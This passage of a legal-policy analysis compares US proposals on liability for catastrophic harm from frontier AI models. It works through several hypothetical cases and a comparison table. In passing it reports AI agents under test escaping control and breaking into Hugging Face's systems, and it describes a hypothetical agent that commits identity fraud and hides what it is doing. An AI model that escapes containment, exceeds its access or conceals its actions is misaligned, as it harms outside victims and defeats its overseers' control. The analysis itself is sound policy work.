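The bill does not apply below these thresholds. A careful developer could cause $50 million of damage twenty times in a year and owe nothing under the bill, but if the year's total were $1.1 billion, the developer would owe the full amount.

Deaths and injuries can also add up over 12 months and across all of one developer's models. A company with hundreds of millions of users might therefore reach 100 deaths through separate accidents, which most people wouldn't call a catastrophe. Claimants would still have to prove that a model caused each death.

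The bill never mentions internal tests, but it probably covers them. Testing is an ordinary part of development, and the bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" and applies wherever a resident of the state suffers the harm. A developer could argue that the dangerous activity is development, training *and* release, so an unreleased model doesn't count, but neither the liability clause nor the residency provision requires a release.

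A developer that releases open weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by models that other people build from the weights. The general rule has no time limit or reference to foreseeability. A court might decide that the open-weight clause replaces the general rule, in which case a developer could reduce its long-term liability by publishing a model's weights instead of keeping them on its own servers.

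Only frontier developers can be liable under the bill. It exempts universities, users, cloud providers and businesses that build products on someone else's model, provided the developer doesn't control them. An independent evaluator would not be liable either. Contracts can't waive victims' claims, force those claims into arbitration or make a customer cover the developer's liability.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for the bill. Frontier AI carries a high risk even with safeguards, and victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. The second reason applies equally to smaller accidents. If the printing company with the wrecked presses can't get the evidence OpenAI holds, it needs help whether it lost $1 million or $1 billion.

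The thresholds make the bill easier to defend politically because they exclude ordinary software mistakes. But they also limit strict liability to the losses that developers are least likely to be able to pay, and the bill doesn't require insurance. It also doesn't charge developers for near misses, which Weil would do.

A year earlier, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, made a general case against state liability laws in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). He argued that safety norms were still forming, that judges lacked technical expertise, and that small companies would struggle with dozens of different state laws. Weil replied that strict liability avoids the last problem because it doesn't require specific precautions, so a developer has the same reason to prevent harm in every state.

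That is mostly right about precautions, but states could still choose different thresholds, exemptions and definitions of loss. A single state's law could also reach far beyond its borders, as the institute's bill would by applying if anyone could buy or access the model in the state, even if the catastrophe happened elsewhere. Developers would probably challenge that reach in court.

### Treating models as products

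The Future of Life Institute's draft *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products, even when a company provides them as an online service, and treat their developers as manufacturers. This would settle most of the dispute in cases like *Garcia*.

This bill sets no minimum level of harm, so one injured person could sue. But the claimant would have to prove that the model was defective under the state's existing tests and some new factors. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer protected it from theft, and how thorough and independent the testing was before deployment. Developers would have to keep records for six years after deployment or release. If records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

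It is unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model. It calls a model a product "for all purposes" of the state's product-liability law, but doesn't say that the law applies without a sale or other distribution. The printing company could cite another clause that makes any developer of a defective model liable for harm the model caused. The developer would reply that the bill relies on existing doctrine, which has always required distribution.

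The bill is stronger on open weights. A developer can escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the change caused the harm. The defense doesn't apply if the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable the change. Removing the safeguards is a change of that kind, so the developer in case D could rarely use this defense.

The bill may also cover more companies than its supporters intend. The institute's summary describes models trained with 10^26 operations, but under the bill a company is a frontier developer if it passed that threshold or controls a sufficiently capable model. A university with its own copy of a powerful open model might qualify, and this bill has no exemption for universities.

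### Bills in Congress

The best-known liability bill in Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. According to PolicyRisk, it would let people sue AI developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A jury could infer a defect from the circumstances of some accidents.

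The bill's sponsors present it mainly as protection for children and other consumers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, they say the technology industry has had long enough to police itself. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would stop developers from using contracts to waive their liability, and would override state law only where the two conflict. That would help the user in case C, but the words "when sold" fit an internal test poorly.

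Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but the bill was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would also move toward product liability. It would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft had not been formally introduced when Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* described it as unlikely to advance in its current form.

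After the July break-in, Senate leaders discussed a narrower duty. Developers would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a release, subject to a challenge in federal court (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The negotiators had published no text, so it's unclear whether victims could sue for a breach. By late September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

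In October, a House Democrat proposed another draft to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### Safe harbors

Other proposals would give developers more protection than they have now. Illinois bill SB 3444 would create a safe harbor, under which developers that met certain conditions would not be liable for "critical harm". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are almost the same as those in the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, so a developer could be strictly liable for a disaster under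 that bill but not liable for the same disaster under SB 3444 if it met the safe harbor's conditions.

The Illinois bill was pending in April 2026. It would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

California's SB 813 (discussed in Frazier 2025) would have shielded developers that complied with standards set by outside organizations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a similar system, in which private bodies authorized and supervised by the government would certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

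Such shields might persuade companies to accept inspections that legislators can't agree to impose. They also give companies some certainty when nobody yet knows what a jury will consider reasonable. But a careful developer already has a good defense under negligence. A shield is therefore most valuable to a developer that passed the inspection and was careless anyway, and the people harmed by that developer would lose a claim they have today. Ball's version avoids much of this problem in case A, because it shields developers from liability for their customers' misconduct, and case A involves an escaped model.

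### Federal override of state law

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would probably leave state liability laws in place. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues, and the House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*). It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

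Liability isn't on that list, so a state could probably still adopt the institute's strict-liability bill. The product-liability bill is slightly more open to challenge. A developer might argue that by letting courts count a lack of independent testing against it, the state has in effect required an outside audit.

The FRONTIER Act sets no rule for who pays after an accident. It would require developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model, a requirement that probably covers the July break-in. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of a disaster with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's hacking test might not have met that standard even on July 10.

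Other federal drafts go further. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but leave judge-made common law alone, according to National Law Review. Under that wording, a victim's ordinary negligence claim would survive, but a state statute on strict liability for catastrophes might not. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws. A bipartisan draft in June would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

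Supporters of a federal override of state laws, including Frazier, want to spare companies from fifty sets of rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thinks its sweeping override would make it harmful on balance. People harmed by tests would be at risk if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, because no federal statute now gives them a general right to compensation.

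### Options between negligence and full strict liability

Under **strict liability to outsiders only**, the developer would pay any outsider its system harmed, while partners and users would rely on negligence, product liability and their contracts. No legislator appears to have proposed this rule in its pure form, so it is a hypothetical option here. The arguments for it are that outsiders never agreed to the risk and that previews would cost the developer less than under a rule covering everyone. The objection is that a careful developer would still have to pay, even if its test greatly benefited the public.

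Porcaro would go further and make the user of a model liable along with the company hosting it. One advantage he sees is that courts wouldn't have to study the latest AI research to judge whether a developer had been careful. But his rule could make a small preview partner pay for damage that only the developer could have prevented.

**One proposed rule would treat an agent's acts like an employee's.** The closest bill to this is Rhode Island's S 358, which Weil helped design. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides what it is doing. Today the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the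 user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

Some torts require intent, so the bill also requires courts to presume that the model had whatever state of mind they would infer from similar behavior by a person. The developer can try to rebut this presumption. Frazier objects that a developer could be held liable despite taking considerable care. Weil sees that as the purpose of the bill, because otherwise an innocent victim bears the loss.

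A broader employee rule could also have the unwelcome effect of exposing a company to punitive damages, if the law treats an accidental break-in as the company's own deliberate act. Many states allow these damages against an employer only if its managers were themselves at fault, and an AI statute could include the same limit.

S 358 was in a Rhode Island Senate committee in June 2025. It covers only people who weren't using the system.

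Under a **presumption of carelessness**, the developer would pay unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed this rule for advanced models that weren't powerful enough to fall under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's stronger malfunction rule works similarly, but applies only after a model has clearly misbehaved.

A presumption gives careful developers a good reason to keep logs. In the earlier example, a victim can trace a $10 million accident 80% of the time with logs and 30% without. With logs, a careful developer loses 10% of the traced cases and expects to pay $0.8 million. If it can't prove its care without logs, it loses every traced case and expects to pay $3 million. Logs therefore save it $2.2 million, compared with $0.7 million under ordinary negligence. A careless developer would still rather have no logs, because it would expect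 to pay $7.2 million with them and $3 million without. An innocent developer could also lose simply because care is hard to prove.

**Strict liability until an independent evaluation.** This is another constructed option. A developer would be strictly liable for a model until an outside evaluator passed it, and liable only for negligence afterward. This reverses Ball's approach, since the developer starts with more liability than today and returns to the ordinary rule by passing the evaluation. Nobody would have to argue about when a beta ends, because strict liability would end when the model passed.

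The developer would have to run hazardous tests to pass the evaluation, and would be strictly liable for any harm they caused. A research prototype like the one in the July break-in might never be evaluated, so it could stay under strict liability permanently. That seems reasonable for a model running without safeguards.

The main weakness of this option is that an evaluator might pass a model by mistake. The FRONTIER Act would make federally licensed evaluators immune from all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except claims for death or serious injury caused by an evaluator's willful misconduct. If Congress combined that immunity with this option, victims of a wrongly approved model would be left with a negligence claim against the developer.

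**Capped liability with compulsory insurance** would make the developer strictly liable to outsiders up to a fixed amount and require it to buy insurance. Nuclear law provides a model, though no legislator appears to have proposed this rule for AI tests. Victims of ordinary accidents would get paid quickly, and developers would know the most they could owe.

The cap would also make the most dangerous tests too cheap. Suppose it were $500 million, and a test had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 billion in damage. The expected harm would be $2 million, but the developer and its insurer would expect to pay only $500,000. If the disaster happened, victims would recover a quarter of their losses.

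### How each rule would treat the cases

The table shows whether each rule would make the developer pay. In cases A to D, the developer took reasonable care. In the last column, Hugging Face is claiming the cost of its investigation and clean-up. The table omits the Senate negotiators' draft and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act because their terms are too uncertain, and the FRONTIER Act because it leaves liability unchanged.

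| Rule | A: test wrecks printer's presses | B: preview destroys partner's database | C: household beta starts a fire | D: criminal uses open weights to attack a hospital | July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US law | No | Depends mostly on the contract | Yes, if it is a defective product | Probably not | Probably not |
| Institute's strict-liability bill | No, harm too small | No, harm too small | Only if the year's harm reaches a threshold | Only if the harm reaches a threshold | No |
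| Institute's product-liability bill | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, if defective | Yes, if defective | Probably not |
| AI LEAD Act | Probably not | Possibly, if defective | Yes, if defective | Possibly, if defective | Probably not |
| Illinois safe harbor | No change | No change | No change | Shields developer if the harm reaches a threshold | No change |
| Shield for certified developers | No change under Ball's plan | No change under Ball's plan | No change, unless a user misused it | May shield developer | No change under Ball's plan |
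| Strict liability to outsiders only | Yes | No | To the neighbor, not the user | Only if the statute covers misuse | Only if the statute counts the loss |
| Rhode Island's S 358 | Yes, if a person's act would be a tort | No | To the neighbor, probably | No, the criminal intended it | Possibly |
| Presumption of carelessness | No, if it proves its care | No, if it proves its care | No, if it proves its care | No, if it proves its care | Only if the statute counts the loss |
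| Strict until evaluated | Yes | Yes, before a pass | Yes, before a pass | Yes, before a pass, if misuse counts | Only if the statute counts the loss |
| Cap with insurance | Yes, up to the cap | No | To the neighbor, up to the cap | Only if the statute covers misuse | Only if the statute counts the loss |

The institute's strict-liability bill would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened just before the bill was published. The break-in killed nobody and didn't stop Hugging Face's service, and there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The bill might not cover the hospital in case D either, unless the attack killed many people or disrupted the wider health system. The product-liability bill would help the victims in cases C and D much more often, although it sounds milder.

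S 358 might help Hugging Face because it can supply the intent that anti-hacking claims usually lack. But as Weil describes the bill, the victim must show that the user couldn't have foreseen the harm. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of its agents, and its staff had already seen agents escape. Read literally, the bill could make a careful developer pay for a break-in but leave a careless developer's victim to sue for negligence, where the economic-loss rule would probably defeat the claim. Legislators could fix this by specifying that a developer testing its own model doesn't count as a user.

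For most of the other rules, the result in the last column depends on how the statute defines loss. The FRONTIER Act offers a useful model by defining property to include "tangible or intangible property", though it uses this definition only to measure catastrophic risk. If a liability statute borrowed those words, Hugging Face would have a better claim for its altered code and copied files. It could recover its staff's time and the cost of outside investigators only if the statute also named the cost of responding to a break-in.
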